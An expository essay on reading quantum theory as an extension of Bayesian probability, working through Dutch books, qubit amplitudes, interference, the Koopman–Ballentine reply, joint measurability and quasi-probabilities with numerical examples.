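# Quantum Probability as an Extension of Bayesian Inference

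## What does Bayesian reasoning assume, and what does quantum theory add?

Quantum theory, the physics of atoms, electrons and light, gives only probabilities for the results of most experiments. It assigns each possible result a complex number, called its amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the probability of that result. Ordinary probability theory has no amplitudes. Andrei Kolmogorov gave it its standard axioms in the 1930s, in terms of sets and weights on those sets, and for a long time afterwards the two subjects had little contact. According to Maassen's *Quantum Probability and Quantum Information Theory* (2026), a group of mathematicians brought them together in the 1970s and 1980s by developing ideas of John von Neumann and Irving Segal into a single "non-commutative" theory of probability that covers both.

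Many statisticians and philosophers are Bayesians, who hold that a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something. Quantum states play the role in quantum theory that probability distributions play in classical probability theory, so perhaps they too are states of belief. The mathematics alone does not settle whether they are. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014) treats this view as the natural reading of the analogy, although it reviews theorems that aim to refute it. How good the analogy is depends on what the Bayesian rules assume.

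### Degrees of belief as prices

In the account Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, an agent's degree of belief in a proposition is the price at which she would be willing to either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false. If that price is 30 cents, her degree of belief is 0.3.

Prices can clash. Suppose three horses run, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and an agent prices "Ash wins" at $0.30, "Birch wins" at $0.30 and "Ash or Birch wins" at $0.50. A bookie who knows nothing about horses can now take her money. He sells her the two single tickets for $0.60 in all and buys the "Ash or Birch" ticket from her for $0.50. Her gains and losses in dollars are these:

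| Winner | Ash ticket (bought) | Birch ticket (bought) | "Ash or Birch" ticket (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Birch | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Cedar | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, such as bets on a horse race that lose a bettor ten cents whichever horse wins. De Finetti called degrees of belief *coherent* if they don't allow a Dutch book. Here a person's degree of belief in a proposition is the price she considers fair for a bet that pays $1 if it is true. A bookie can make a Dutch book against any prices that break one of three axioms: no price is negative, a bet on a certainty costs exactly $1, and the price of a bet that either of two mutually exclusive propositions is true is the sum of their separate prices (the sum rule). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch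 Book Arguments* gives the general result, with the payoffs for each case. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can force a loss on someone whose prices obey the axioms.

The argument does not fully prove that incoherence is irrational. An agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookie clever enough to exploit her. Alan Hájek has also pointed out that her incoherent prices would guarantee her a gain if she and the bookie swapped sides on every trade. Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the lost money is only a symptom. The agent at the races is inconsistent because she values the Ash and Birch tickets at 60 cents together but the single "Ash or Birch" ticket at 50, although the pair and the single ticket pay the same prize in exactly the same cases.

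Coherence also requires conditional beliefs to follow the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B), where P(A given B) is her price for a ticket on A that the seller refunds if B proves false. If she prices B at $0.50 and "A and B" at $0.20, her price for the refundable ticket has to be $0.40. If she would pay $0.60 instead, the bookie can sell her that ticket, buy an "A and B" ticket from her for $0.20, and sell her, for $0.30, a ticket that pays $0.60 if B is true. She then loses $0.10 whether or not B is true.

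The product rule holds equally with A and B exchanged. Equating the two versions and dividing gives Bayes' rule, which for a hypothesis H and data D reads

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D).

The University of Oregon's *Bayesian Statistics* (2009), a set of lecture notes for physicists, applies Bayes' rule to the Monty Hall game. A car stands behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Each door had a prior probability of 1/3 of hiding the car. The host would open door 3 half the time if the car were behind door 1, always if it were behind door 2, and never if it were behind door 3. Bayes' rule gives posterior probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 0 for doors 1, 2 and 3, so the contestant should switch to door 2. The rule only relates probabilities that an agent holds at one time.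 Conditionalisation is the further norm that she should adopt her old P(H given D) as her new P(H) once she learns D.

The physicist Richard Cox derived the same rules in 1946 without using betting. Van Horn (2003) states Cox's theorem in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*. A system of plausible reasoning is probability theory, up to a change of scale, if it gives each proposition a single real number, agrees with ordinary logic and meets a few further common-sense requirements.

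### One algebra for all propositions

The betting argument and Cox's theorem both assume that any two propositions A and B can be combined into a further proposition, "A and B", which is also true or false. These combinations obey the laws of ordinary logic, including the distributive law, by which A is the same proposition as "(A and B) or (A and not B)". Mathematicians call a system of propositions with these properties a Boolean algebra.

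If all of an agent's propositions lie in one Boolean algebra, she can list every full combination of answers and assign each a probability. Pitowsky (2008), in *Quantum Mechanics as a Theory of Probability*, uses the example of rolling a die and flipping a coin. There are twelve combinations, and any probability for the die alone or the coin alone is a sum over some of the twelve. Those twelve probabilities form a joint distribution, which is one ordinary probability distribution over the results of several measurements. A coherent agent with opinions on a thousand such questions likewise has a single distribution that determines all her probabilities, including those for questions nobody will ever ask.

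Pitowsky requires every event in such a scheme to have a workable procedure for deciding whether it happened, since otherwise nobody can settle a bet on it. One race settles all three tickets at once, and the bookie's guaranteed profit depends on that. But quantum theory has many pairs of events A and B for which finding out about A rules out finding out about B. No one can pay out on "A and B" for such a pair, so the step from separate prices to a joint distribution needs some other defence.

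### A two-level system

The simplest quantum system, the qubit, has two levels. The spin of an electron is a standard example. Measuring it along a vertical axis, Z, always gives one of two results, up or down. Measuring it along a horizontal axis, X, also gives one of two results, plus or minus.

Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, introduces quantum states by way of ordinary uncertainty about a bit, which one can write as a column of two non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The state vector of a qubit is also a column of two numbers, but these are complex, and it is their squared sizes that sum to 1. They are the amplitudes. Take the state

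ψ = (√3/2) up + (1/2) down.

Its squared amplitudes are 3/4 and 1/4, so a Z measurement gives up with probability 0.75 and down with probability 0.25.

Choosing a measurement means choosing a basis, here two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each outcome. For Z these are up = (1, 0) and down = (0, 1). For X they are plus = (1/√2, 1/√2) and minus = (1/√2, −1/√2). The amplitude for an outcome is the inner product of its vector with the state vector. To compute it, we take the complex conjugate of the outcome's entries if they are not real, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, and add the products. For X plus on ψ, the amplitude is (√3 + 1)/(2√2), or about 0.966, and squaring it gives a probability of 0.933. The probability of X minus is the remaining 0.067.

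The Z probabilities do not determine the X probabilities. Changing the second amplitude from 1/2 to −1/2 leaves the probability of Z up at 0.75 but lowers the probability of X plus from 0.933 to 0.067. The probabilities for one measurement are therefore not enough to predict another, which also depends on the signs (in general, the complex phases) of the amplitudes.

On the usual understanding, no further fact about the qubit would sharpen these predictions. Caves, Fuchs and Schack, in *Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities*, identify this as the difference between classical and quantum probability. Someone with maximal information about a classical system can answer every question about it, whereas someone who knows ψ, which is maximal information about a qubit, can still only assign probabilities to the outcomes of most measurements.

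### Density operators and the Born rule

State vectors cannot express every kind of uncertainty. If an experimenter tosses a coin and prepares the qubit as up or plus depending on the result, the average of the two vectors does not have length 1, so it is not a state vector. A density operator, written ρ, can represent this uncertainty. It is a square matrix that is positive, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal entries sum to 1. Multiplying a state vector, written as a column, by its conjugated row gives the corresponding density operator. For ψ, this is the matrix with rows (0.75, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.25), whose diagonal entries are the Z probabilities. The average of two density operators is also a density operator, so the qubit prepared by coin toss is described by the average of the matrices for up and plus.

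Watrous points out that, because of this averaging, an equal mixture of up and down has the same density operator as an equal mixture of plus and minus, with 1/2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. No measurement can distinguish the two preparations, even over many runs. The density operator determines every prediction for the system but doesn't record how it was prepared.

Each outcome of a measurement in a basis also has a matrix, the projection E formed by multiplying the outcome's column vector by its conjugate transpose. In its general form, the Born rule gives the outcome's probability as Tr(ρE), the trace of the product ρE, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the outcome X plus, every entry of E is 1/2, so the probability for ψ is half the sum of the four entries of ρ, or (0.75 + 0.433 + 0.433 + 0.25)/2 = 0.933, as before.

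E in this formula need not be a projection. A generalised measurement, or POVM, is any set of positive operators that sum to the identity matrix, one operator per outcome. A Z detector that misreports one time in ten is an example. Its operator for "reads up" has 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and on ψ it reads up with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A generalised measurement can also have more outcomes than the system has levels. Watrous describes a qubit measurement with four outcomes, whose vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. On ψ these outcomes have probabilities of about 0.375, 0.412, 0.106 and 0.106.

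### Measurements that do not commute

Two operators commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. The operators for Z up and X plus do not commute. One order gives the matrix with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 0), and the other gives rows (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0). Sharp measurements, those whose operators are projections, can be performed jointly exactly when their operators commute. The same condition determines whether Boolean logic applies to the projections together, since a lemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* states that two projections commute exactly when they lie in a common Boolean algebra.

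Z up and X plus are not compatible, and the distributive law fails for them. In the standard quantum account, an event is a subspace, and "and" means the overlap of two subspaces. For ψ's qubit, Z up, X plus and X minus are three different lines through the origin, which can be drawn on paper. Z up meets each of the other two only at the origin, which represents the impossible event. Hence "(Z up and X plus) or (Z up and X minus)" is impossible. By the distributive law it should be the same event as Z up, which has probability 0.75 on ψ. Pitowsky compares the axioms for classical and quantum events and finds that they share all but one. The extra quantum axiom amounts to this failure of the distributive law. Under it, no event is compatible with all the others, except the impossible event and the certain one.

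Some philosophers, including Hilary Putnam, concluded that the world has a non-classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a less radical reading, in which the propositions are about measurement results. Since some measurements exclude each other, we should not expect their results to form a single Boolean algebra, and logic itself is unchanged. This leaves unexplained why the propositions have the structure of subspaces rather than a more general one. On either reading, the agent no longer has the classical list of full combinations. *Vistas of Algebraic Probability, Quantum Computation and Information* (Falcó and Matthies, 2026) describes the result as a probability theory without a global sample space.

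### The classical theory as the diagonal case

Classical probability is the special case of quantum probability in which all density operators and measurement operators are diagonal in one fixed basis. The diagonal entries p₁, p₂, … of a density operator ρ are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form an ordinary probability distribution over the basis alternatives. The diagonal entries e₁, e₂, … of a measurement operator lie between 0 and 1, and each is the probability of the outcome given one alternative. These operators all commute, and the trace in the Born rule reduces to p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …, which is the law of total probability. Leifer and Spekkens (2011), in *Towards a Formulation of Quantum Theory as a Causally Neutral Theory*, find that classical Bayesian inference is fully recovered when every state is diagonal in a preferred basis.

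The Oregon lecture notes apply this formalism to the Monty Hall game. The prior is a three-by-three matrix with 1/3 in each diagonal entry. The host's opening door 3 is a measurement outcome whose operator has 1/2, 1 and 0 on the diagonal. The Lüders rule, the standard quantum formula for the state after a measurement, then gives a matrix with 1/3, 2/3 and 0 on the diagonal, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives.

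A diagonal density operator behaves like a classical probability distribution only if the measurements are restricted too. If a qubit's density operator has 0.75 and 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, anyone who measures only Z can treat the qubit as a biased coin. But a laboratory can also measure X, which has no counterpart for a coin. The Born rule then gives plus a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.933 for the pure state ψ = √0.75|0⟩ + √0.25|1⟩, which has the same Z probabilities.

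A *context* is the full set of outcomes that one measurement distinguishes. Within any one context, the Born rule gives probabilities that obey every classical axiom. What it adds is a relation between the probabilities in different contexts. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) stresses that without quantum theory, an agent's gambles on mutually exclusive experiments need not be related. Suppose an agent prices a bet on Z up at 0.75 and a bet on X plus at 0.99. No bookie can make a Dutch book from those two prices, because nobody can settle both bets on the same qubit. But no density operator yields both numbers. With 0.75 and 0.25 on the diagonal, positivity limits the off-diagonal entries to a magnitude of at most 0.433, so the probability of X plus must lie between 0.067 and 0.933. The state ψ gives the upper limit.

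The programme of reading quantum theory as extended Bayesian inference holds that this extra constraint is the same kind of rule as the sum and product rules. Its versions have different starting points, and *Are Non-Boolean Event Structures the Precedence or Consequence of Quantum Probability?* (2019) contrasts two of them. Pitowsky and Jeffrey Bub start from the non-Boolean events and derive the Born rule through Gleason's theorem. QBists, who follow Fuchs and Schack in taking quantum states as one agent's personal beliefs, want to start from the Born rule itself. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) puts their view this way: quantum theory is "nothing other than probability theory, properly supplemented with new norms". Leifer and Spekkens look for quantum counterparts of conditional probability and Bayes' rule. David Deutsch and David Wallace, whose theorem is the subject of *Everettian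 probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), argue from rational preference but regard the quantum state as part of the physical world, not as anyone's belief.

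## Does interference break the law of total probability?

A ball has to roll through one of two gates before it can reach a target. Its chance of a hit is the chance that it takes the left gate times the chance of a hit from there, plus the same product for the right gate. This is the law of total probability. For any two events A and B,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A).

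The law of total probability follows from the sum and product rules, but many physicists have held that electrons break it. The best-known version of this claim is in Richard Feynman's 1951 paper on the concept of probability in quantum mechanics, where he wrote that nature's "laws of combining probabilities were not those of the classical probability theory" of Laplace. Feynman's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, because on the same page he left the concept of probability as it was and said only that the method of calculating probabilities had changed, as Dzhafarov and Kon (2017) point out in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*.

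Feynman's evidence was the double-slit experiment, in which a source fires electrons at a barrier with two slits and a detector behind the barrier counts arrivals at one point. Suppose 1% of the electrons arrive with only slit 1 open and 1% with only slit 2 open. With both open, bullets would arrive at a rate of 2%, but electrons arrive at a rate anywhere from 0 to 4%, depending on where the detector is. At some points, opening a second slit therefore stops the arrivals. This departure from the sum is called interference. Feynman reasoned that if each electron went through one slit or the other, the two probabilities would have to add. Since they don't, he told students in his 1964 lectures not to say that an electron takes one slit or the other when nothing at the slits records its path.

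Others went further. According to *Ambiguities in the derivation of retrodictive probability*, Henry Margenau thought a failure of the same formula required a special "quantum probability". The Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Classical probability does not apply to quantum systems (causal inference edition)* (2013) that the two-slit results violate the product rule itself.

### Where the missing 0.433 comes from

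The qubit from the previous section shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Its state is ψ = (√3/2) up + (1/2) down, and a direct X measurement gives plus with probability 0.933. Suppose someone measures Z first and discards the result. The Z result is up with probability 0.75 and down with probability 0.25, and the qubit is left in the corresponding state. From either state, X gives plus half the time, so the total probability of plus is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5.

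The amplitudes account for the difference. Each route to plus has an amplitude, which is the product of the amplitudes for its two steps:

- via up: (√3/2) × (1/√2) ≈ 0.612
- via down: (1/2) × (1/√2) ≈ 0.354

If nobody measures Z, quantum theory adds the amplitudes and then squares the sum:

(0.612 + 0.354)² = 0.612² + 0.354² + 2 × 0.612 × 0.354 = 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.433 = 0.933.

If somebody does measure Z, we square the amplitudes before adding them, which gives 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5. This is 0.433 less than the probability without the measurement, and the difference is the cross term. Amplitudes follow a sum over intermediate steps, as *Topics in Quantum Measurement and Quantum Noise* notes, but their squares do not. For the outcome X minus, the route via down has the opposite sign, so the cross term is −0.433 and the probability is 0.067. The two cross terms cancel, so the probabilities of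 plus and minus still sum to 1.

The ordinary correction for overlapping events, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), cannot account for interference, even if some electrons go through both slits. That correction can only lower the sum, whereas *Guide to Mathematical Concepts of Quantum Theory* (2008) notes that the interference term can have either sign.

### The reply of Koopman and Ballentine

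The mathematician Bernard Koopman answered Feynman in 1955, calling the idea that quantum mechanics overturns the laws of probability "the product of a confused view" of those laws. The physicist Leslie Ballentine made the same objection in 1986. *Relational causality and classical probability* (2014) quotes him as saying that Feynman's argument "draws its radical conclusion from an incorrect application of probability theory".

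On their account, the mistake is writing P(x) instead of P(x given C), where C is the experimental arrangement. Feynman's double-slit argument compares probabilities under three different arrangements: only slit 1 open (C₁), only slit 2 open (C₂), and both open (C₃). No axiom of probability relates P(x given C₃) to P(x given C₁) + P(x given C₂), so the difference between them doesn't violate any.

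Porta Mana (2020), in *The rule of conditional probability is valid in quantum theory*, a reply to Gelman and a co-author, notes that experimenters can put detectors at the slits with any efficiency from zero to perfect. Interference fades as the efficiency rises, and the law of total probability holds in every one of these experiments. The same is true of the qubit. The table includes the Z detector from the previous section that misreports one time in ten, assuming it disturbs the qubit only as much as quantum theory requires.

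| Experiment | First reading is up | Plus, after reading up | Plus, after reading down | Plus overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | no reading | – | – | 0.933 |
| Imperfect Z detector, then X | 0.70 | 0.686 | 0.933 | 0.760 |
| Perfect Z detector, then X | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The middle row satisfies the law of total probability, since 0.70 × 0.686 + 0.30 × 0.933 = 0.760, and so does the bottom row. The top row has no Z reading, so there are no cases to sum over.

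The table yields a contradiction only if the figures 0.75 and 0.50 from the bottom row also apply to the top row, which requires two assumptions. The first is that the qubit has a Z value, up or down, even when nobody measures Z. The second is that the chance of plus, given that value, is the same whether or not anyone measures it. *The Inference Framework* (2022), which follows an analysis by the physicist Ariel Caticha, identifies the second assumption in the double-slit case as the claim that if the particle passes through slit a, it makes no difference whether slit b is open. It keeps the idea that the particle takes one slit, drops this second assumption, and concludes that quantum mechanics can be non-local.

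Interference alone does not prove that an unmeasured Z has no value. If Z has a value, and it is up with probability 0.75, then an overall probability of 0.933 for plus requires the chance of plus to be at least 0.911 given up and at least 0.732 given down. These numbers are odd but consistent. They look odder beside the state (√3/2) up − (1/2) down, which has the same Z probabilities but gives plus with probability 0.067, so the chance of plus given up can be at most 0.089. Anyone who believes that an unmeasured Z has a value must therefore accept that something besides that value affects the X result.

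Dzhafarov and Kon reach a similar conclusion about the two-slit experiment. They prove that a direct influence, in which closing one slit changes how particles pass through the other, can account for any probabilities the experiment yields. They add that this may fail with more than two slits. The argument against pre-existing values needs the theorems that rule out joint distributions, which rest on richer sets of measurements. *The Inference Framework*'s conclusion of non-locality is also premature, because it assumes that the particle went through one slit.

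### Changing the numbers instead

The physicist Saul Youssef draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. In *Quantum Mechanics as Complex Probability Theory*, he supposes that the particle does go through one slit or the other and blames conventional probability theory. In *Physics with exotic probability theory* (2001), he repeats Cox's derivation without requiring probabilities to be real and non-negative, and finds that complex numbers satisfy the same sum and product rules.

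His example is an interferometer, in which a half-silvered mirror splits a particle's path in two and a second one recombines the paths in front of two detectors. A "probability" gains a factor of i, the square root of −1, each time the particle bounces off a mirror. Each route to the first detector includes one bounce off an ordinary mirror, so both gain the same factor there. On one route the particle also bounces off both half-silvered mirrors, for a further factor of i × i = −1, while on the other it passes through both. The two contributions cancel, so all the particles arrive at the second detector, as they do in the laboratory.

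Youssef's complex probabilities reproduce the physics, but they are amplitudes under another name. They cannot be degrees of belief in the sense of Ramsey and de Finetti, because those are defined by betting prices, which must be real numbers. Youssef has to square their magnitudes to predict any frequency, and the squares obey the ordinary sum rule only for sets of propositions whose cross terms vanish. Koopman and Ballentine reach the same restriction without changing probability theory.

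### What the reply leaves out

Porta Mana uses an urn example to show that the reply has little to do with quantum theory. The urn holds one blue ball and one red ball, and somebody draws twice. In setup A, a blue ball goes back into the urn after the first draw and a red one does not. In setup B, a red ball goes back and a blue one does not. The chance of blue on the second draw is 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B. The law of total probability appears to fail if one uses the conditional probabilities from B to calculate the total for A, but that is no reason to revise probability theory.

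But the reply saves the axioms by giving each experiment its own probability space, with nothing connecting the spaces. The axioms do not relate the urn's setup A to its setup B, and if the reply is the whole explanation, they do not relate measuring X alone to measuring Z and then X either.

One can try to merge the two experiments' probability spaces by assigning probabilities to the experiments themselves. Porta Mana points out that people need such probabilities when they are unsure which experiment took place, as they often are. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a colleague secretly measures Z before the X measurement. The overall probability of plus is then (0.933 + 0.5)/2 = 0.717. If the result is plus, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the colleague measured Z from 0.5 to 0.349. Quantum cryptographers reason this way when they test for an eavesdropper. Dzhafarov and Kon object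 that the choice of experiment need not be random, since a laboratory could run with both slits open for a year and then close one for the next. They would rather label each random variable with its experiment than condition on the experiment as if it were an event. Both approaches take 0.933 and 0.5 as inputs, and neither derives one from the other.

Fuchs and Schack (2013) explain in *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* that the betting argument has the same gap. The Dutch book for the product rule works only if someone learns whether the refundable ticket's condition held. So a bookie cannot exploit an agent who prices a ticket on plus at $0.933 if X is the only measurement and at $0.50 if a Z measurement comes first. Only one of the two experiments will take place on this qubit, and the stake on the other is refunded.

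Fuchs and Schack use this gap to define what an agent believes about unmeasured outcomes. If she would bet on X at the same odds whether or not Z is measured, she judges that Z has an outcome even when nobody measures it. An agent who bets at 0.933 in one case and 0.5 in the other judges that it does not. Both attitudes are compatible with Dutch-book coherence. On this view, applying the law of total probability to a measurement that nobody makes expresses a belief about the world, which an agent may reasonably give up.

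They also defend Feynman, though they had long been dissatisfied with his argument. They think Koopman and Ballentine put too much weight on his word "changed". Feynman knew that the arrangements differed, and he added a way to calculate the probabilities in one arrangement from quantities that belong to the others.

Quantum theory does connect the experiments. Write u and v for the probabilities of the two routes to plus when somebody measures Z first, here 0.375 and 0.125. If nobody measures Z, the probability of plus can differ from u + v by at most 2√(uv). That gives 0.5 ± 0.433, the same limits that positivity of the density operator imposed in the previous section. This bound does not apply to the urns. The two routes to a second blue ball in setup B have probabilities 0 and 1/4, so the quantum bound would be zero, but the probability in setup A exceeds their sum by 1/2. Andrei Khrennikov's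 *Probabilistic foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information* argues that a change of context alone can produce an interference term in ordinary probabilities, but that the general formula also allows a "hyperbolic" calculus that differs from the quantum one.

The connection is much stronger than a bound. Fuchs and Schack note that for a system with d levels, the probabilities for d + 1 suitably chosen measurements determine the state, and hence the probabilities for every other measurement. A qubit needs three measurements, along the perpendicular axes Z, X and Y. For ψ, the probabilities of up along Z, plus along X and plus along Y are 0.75, 0.933 and 0.5. Doubling each and subtracting 1 gives the coordinates 0.5, 0.866 and 0. To find the probability of plus along the direction halfway between Z and X, add the first two coordinates and divide by √2 to get 0.966, which converts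 back to a probability of (1 + 0.966)/2 = 0.983. An agent with a separate probability space for each experiment could assign that outcome any probability from 0 to 1 without incurring a sure loss.

A generalised probability theory must keep the classical axioms within each experiment and include a rule for how probabilities for some experiments limit those for others. Ordinary probability theory, combined with the assumption that measurements reveal existing values, is one such theory, and its rule is the law of total probability applied across experiments. Quantum theory is another, and its rule is the same law with the cross term added.

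Whether the linking rule belongs to probability theory is less clear. Dzhafarov and Kon treat quantum theory as a special-purpose supplement to probability theory, like knowing how a die's maker shaped it. Porta Mana (2018), in *Quantum theory within the probability calculus*, argues that the only physical content is the geometry of the set of quantum states, which nobody has explained and which ordinary probability can accommodate. Fuchs and Schack call the Born rule an "empirical addition" to Bayesian reasoning.

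The rule is more general than the comparison with a die suggests. A die's bias is a fact about one die, but the quantum limits apply to every qubit, whatever it is made of. Like the sum rule, they relate an agent's probabilities without fixing any of them. But an agent whose prices break the sum rule can be made to lose whatever happens, while an agent who prices Z up at 0.75 and X plus at 0.99 will lose in the long run only if quantum theory is true.

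## Can one joint distribution cover measurements that do not commute?

Physicists often say that non-commuting measurements have no joint distribution. For a single state and two measurements this is false, because anyone can write one down by multiplying. On the state ψ of the earlier sections, Z gives up with probability 0.75 and X gives plus with probability 0.933. Treating the two results as independent gives this table:

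| | X plus | X minus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z up | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| Z down | 0.233 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.933 | 0.067 | 1 |

No entry is negative, and the totals are the Born rule's probabilities. Independence is only one of many choices. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) restates the limits that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out for a joint distribution with given totals. Here these limits allow "up and plus" any probability from 0.683 to 0.75, and each choice fixes the other three entries. No experiment on ψ can distinguish between these tables, since nobody can jointly observe sharp Z and sharp X on the same qubit.

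A joint distribution for measurements that do not commute is impossible only if we also require that a single measurement produce it for every state, that it agree with several overlapping experiments, or that the values it covers be the same in every context.

### One measurement for every state

No device produces the joint distribution obtained by multiplying the probabilities of the separate outcomes. A device's operators do not depend on the qubit's state, so if a coin toss decides which of two states to prepare, the device's probabilities must be the average of those for the two states. Suppose the coin chooses between up and plus. Multiplying gives the outcome "up and plus" a probability of 1 × 0.5 for the first state and 0.5 × 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5. But the density operator for a qubit prepared this way gives up and plus a probability of 0.75 each, and their product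 is 0.5625, which differs from the average.

*Coexistence of qubit effects* (Busch and Schmidt, 2008) defines two measurements as jointly measurable if a single generalised measurement, which physicists call the parent, yields for every state a joint distribution whose totals match the distributions of the two measurements. A parent for Z and X would have four positive operators, one for each pair of results. The operators for "up and plus" and "up and minus" would have to add up to the projection for up.

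Sharp Z and sharp X have no parent, as expected of sharp measurements that do not commute. Suppose they had one. Its operators for "up and plus" and "up and minus" would add up to the projection for up. If two positive operators add up to the projection onto a line, each is a multiple of that projection, so the operator for "up and plus" would be a multiple of the projection for up. By the same reasoning, it would also be a multiple of the projection for plus. Up and plus are different lines, so the operator would have to be zero. The same argument makes the other three operators zero, but the four must sum to the identity.

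A natural candidate shows how the attempt fails. Let X also stand for the matrix that is the projection for plus minus the projection for minus, and let Z be the projection for up minus the projection for down. If one scores each result +1 or −1, then Tr(ρX) and Tr(ρZ) are the average scores. On ψ they are 0.866 and 0.5, the coordinates from the previous section. Gühne, Haapasalo and colleagues (2021), in *Incompatible measurements in quantum information science*, consider the four operators

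G(a, b) = (1 + aX + bZ)/4,

where a and b are each +1 or −1. Adding the two operators that share a value of a leaves (1 + aX)/2, which is exactly the projection for that X result. The totals are therefore right for every state. On ψ the entries are these:

| | X plus | X minus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z up | 0.5915 | 0.1585 | 0.75 |
| Z down | 0.3415 | −0.0915 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.933 | 0.067 | 1 |

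The entry for "down and minus" is (1 − 0.866 − 0.5)/4, or about −0.092, so it cannot be a probability. The operator that gives this entry is not positive, because its smallest eigenvalue is (1 − √2)/4.

Blurring the measurements enough removes the problem. Blurring replaces X and Z with μX and μZ, where the sharpness μ lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to noise flipping each sharp result with probability (1 − μ)/2. The smallest eigenvalue becomes (1 − μ√2)/4, which is nonnegative when μ is at most 1/√2, or about 0.707. At that limit, noise flips each of the two readings 14.6% of the time. In 1986 Paul Busch proved that no other choice of operators allows a larger μ.

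Gühne and colleagues describe a simple way to build this device. A coin toss decides whether to measure along the direction halfway between Z and X or the direction halfway between X and the reverse of Z. Along the first direction, a positive result counts as "up and plus" and a negative one as "down and minus". Along the second, a positive result counts as "down and plus" and a negative one as "up and minus". The previous section found that ψ gives a positive result along the first direction with probability 0.983, so "up and plus" has half that probability, 0.4915. The other three probabilities are 0.315 for "down and plus", 0.185 for "up and minus" and 0.0085 for "down and minus". A bookie can settle tickets on all four results, so Dutch-book coherence applies to them in full.

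The two sharpnesses need not be equal. A joint measurement of X and Z exists exactly when the squares of their sharpnesses add up to at most 1. *Compatibility of Pauli Observables* (McNulty, Facchi and Pascazio, 2026) starts from this condition and extends this kind of trade-off to larger families of observables. A Z detector that misreports one time in ten has sharpness 0.8, which allows an X sharpness of at most 0.6, or one error in five. The experiment in the previous section that used this Z detector and then measured X reached that limit. It gave plus with probability 0.760, which is 0.8 × 0.933 + 0.2 × 0.067.

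McNulty and colleagues also find that the pairs of sharpnesses one device can achieve for X and Z are the same as the pairs of absolute X and Z coordinates one qubit state can have. The limit on measuring X and Z together is therefore the same as the limit on predicting both. This match holds for X, Y and Z and their products on several qubits, but it fails for some other measurements. When one device measures X, Y and Z, the squares of the three sharpnesses must add up to at most 1. If each sharpness is 1/√3, the parent is a rotated version of the tetrahedral measurement from the first section.

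### Negative probabilities

The candidate's first table, with its sharp totals and its entry of −0.0915, is a *quasi-probability*. *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (Surace, 2026) defines the term using Kolmogorov's axioms without the requirement that probabilities be non-negative, and also allows complex values.

Eugene Wigner introduced the best-known quasi-probability, a function of a particle's position and momentum, in 1932. Summing over momentum gives the correct distribution for position, and summing over position gives the correct one for momentum, but for many states the function is negative in places. John Kirkwood in 1933 and Paul Dirac in 1945 found another kind, which works for any two measurements. For a pure state, the Kirkwood–Dirac value for "down and minus" is the product of the amplitudes from ψ to down, from down to minus, and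 from minus back to ψ. That is 0.5 × (−0.707) × 0.259 = −0.0915, the same number as before. The match is exact for every state whose Y coordinate is zero. For other states the Kirkwood–Dirac values are complex.

Quasi-probabilities restore the law of total probability. The entries for plus add up to 0.5915 + 0.3415 = 0.933 with no cross term, because the entries already include the interference. But they cannot all be betting prices. An agent who values a ticket on "down and minus" at −$0.0915 would pay a bookie nine cents to take it, even though holding the ticket can never lose money. Conditional probabilities can also exceed 1. Dividing 0.3415 by 0.25, the probability of down, gives plus a "probability" of 1.366 given down.

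In Surace's reconstruction, quasi-probabilities measure some property of statements other than degree of belief, and consistency principles fix how they add and how to condition on them. Ordinary probabilities are the special case that remains well behaved when restricted to any smaller set of statements. Someone who reads quantum states as beliefs can calculate with quasi-probabilities but needs something else to base bets on.

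### Four pairs and one distribution

Nobody can check a joint probability table for sharp Z and X, because no experiment can observe its entries. A test needs several pairs of measurements that can be performed together, with each measurement appearing in more than one pair.

If every two of three sharp measurements commute, all three can be performed at once, and a joint distribution exists. Blurred measurements can be compatible in pairs but not all together. At a sharpness of 0.65, any two of X, Y and Z have a parent measurement, since 2 × 0.65² is 0.845, which is below the limit of 1. The three together do not, since 3 × 0.65² is 1.27. For sharp measurements, a joint distribution can fail to exist only if there is a loop of at least four measurements in which neighbours commute and the others do not, a result that Gühne and colleagues credit to Xu and Cabello.

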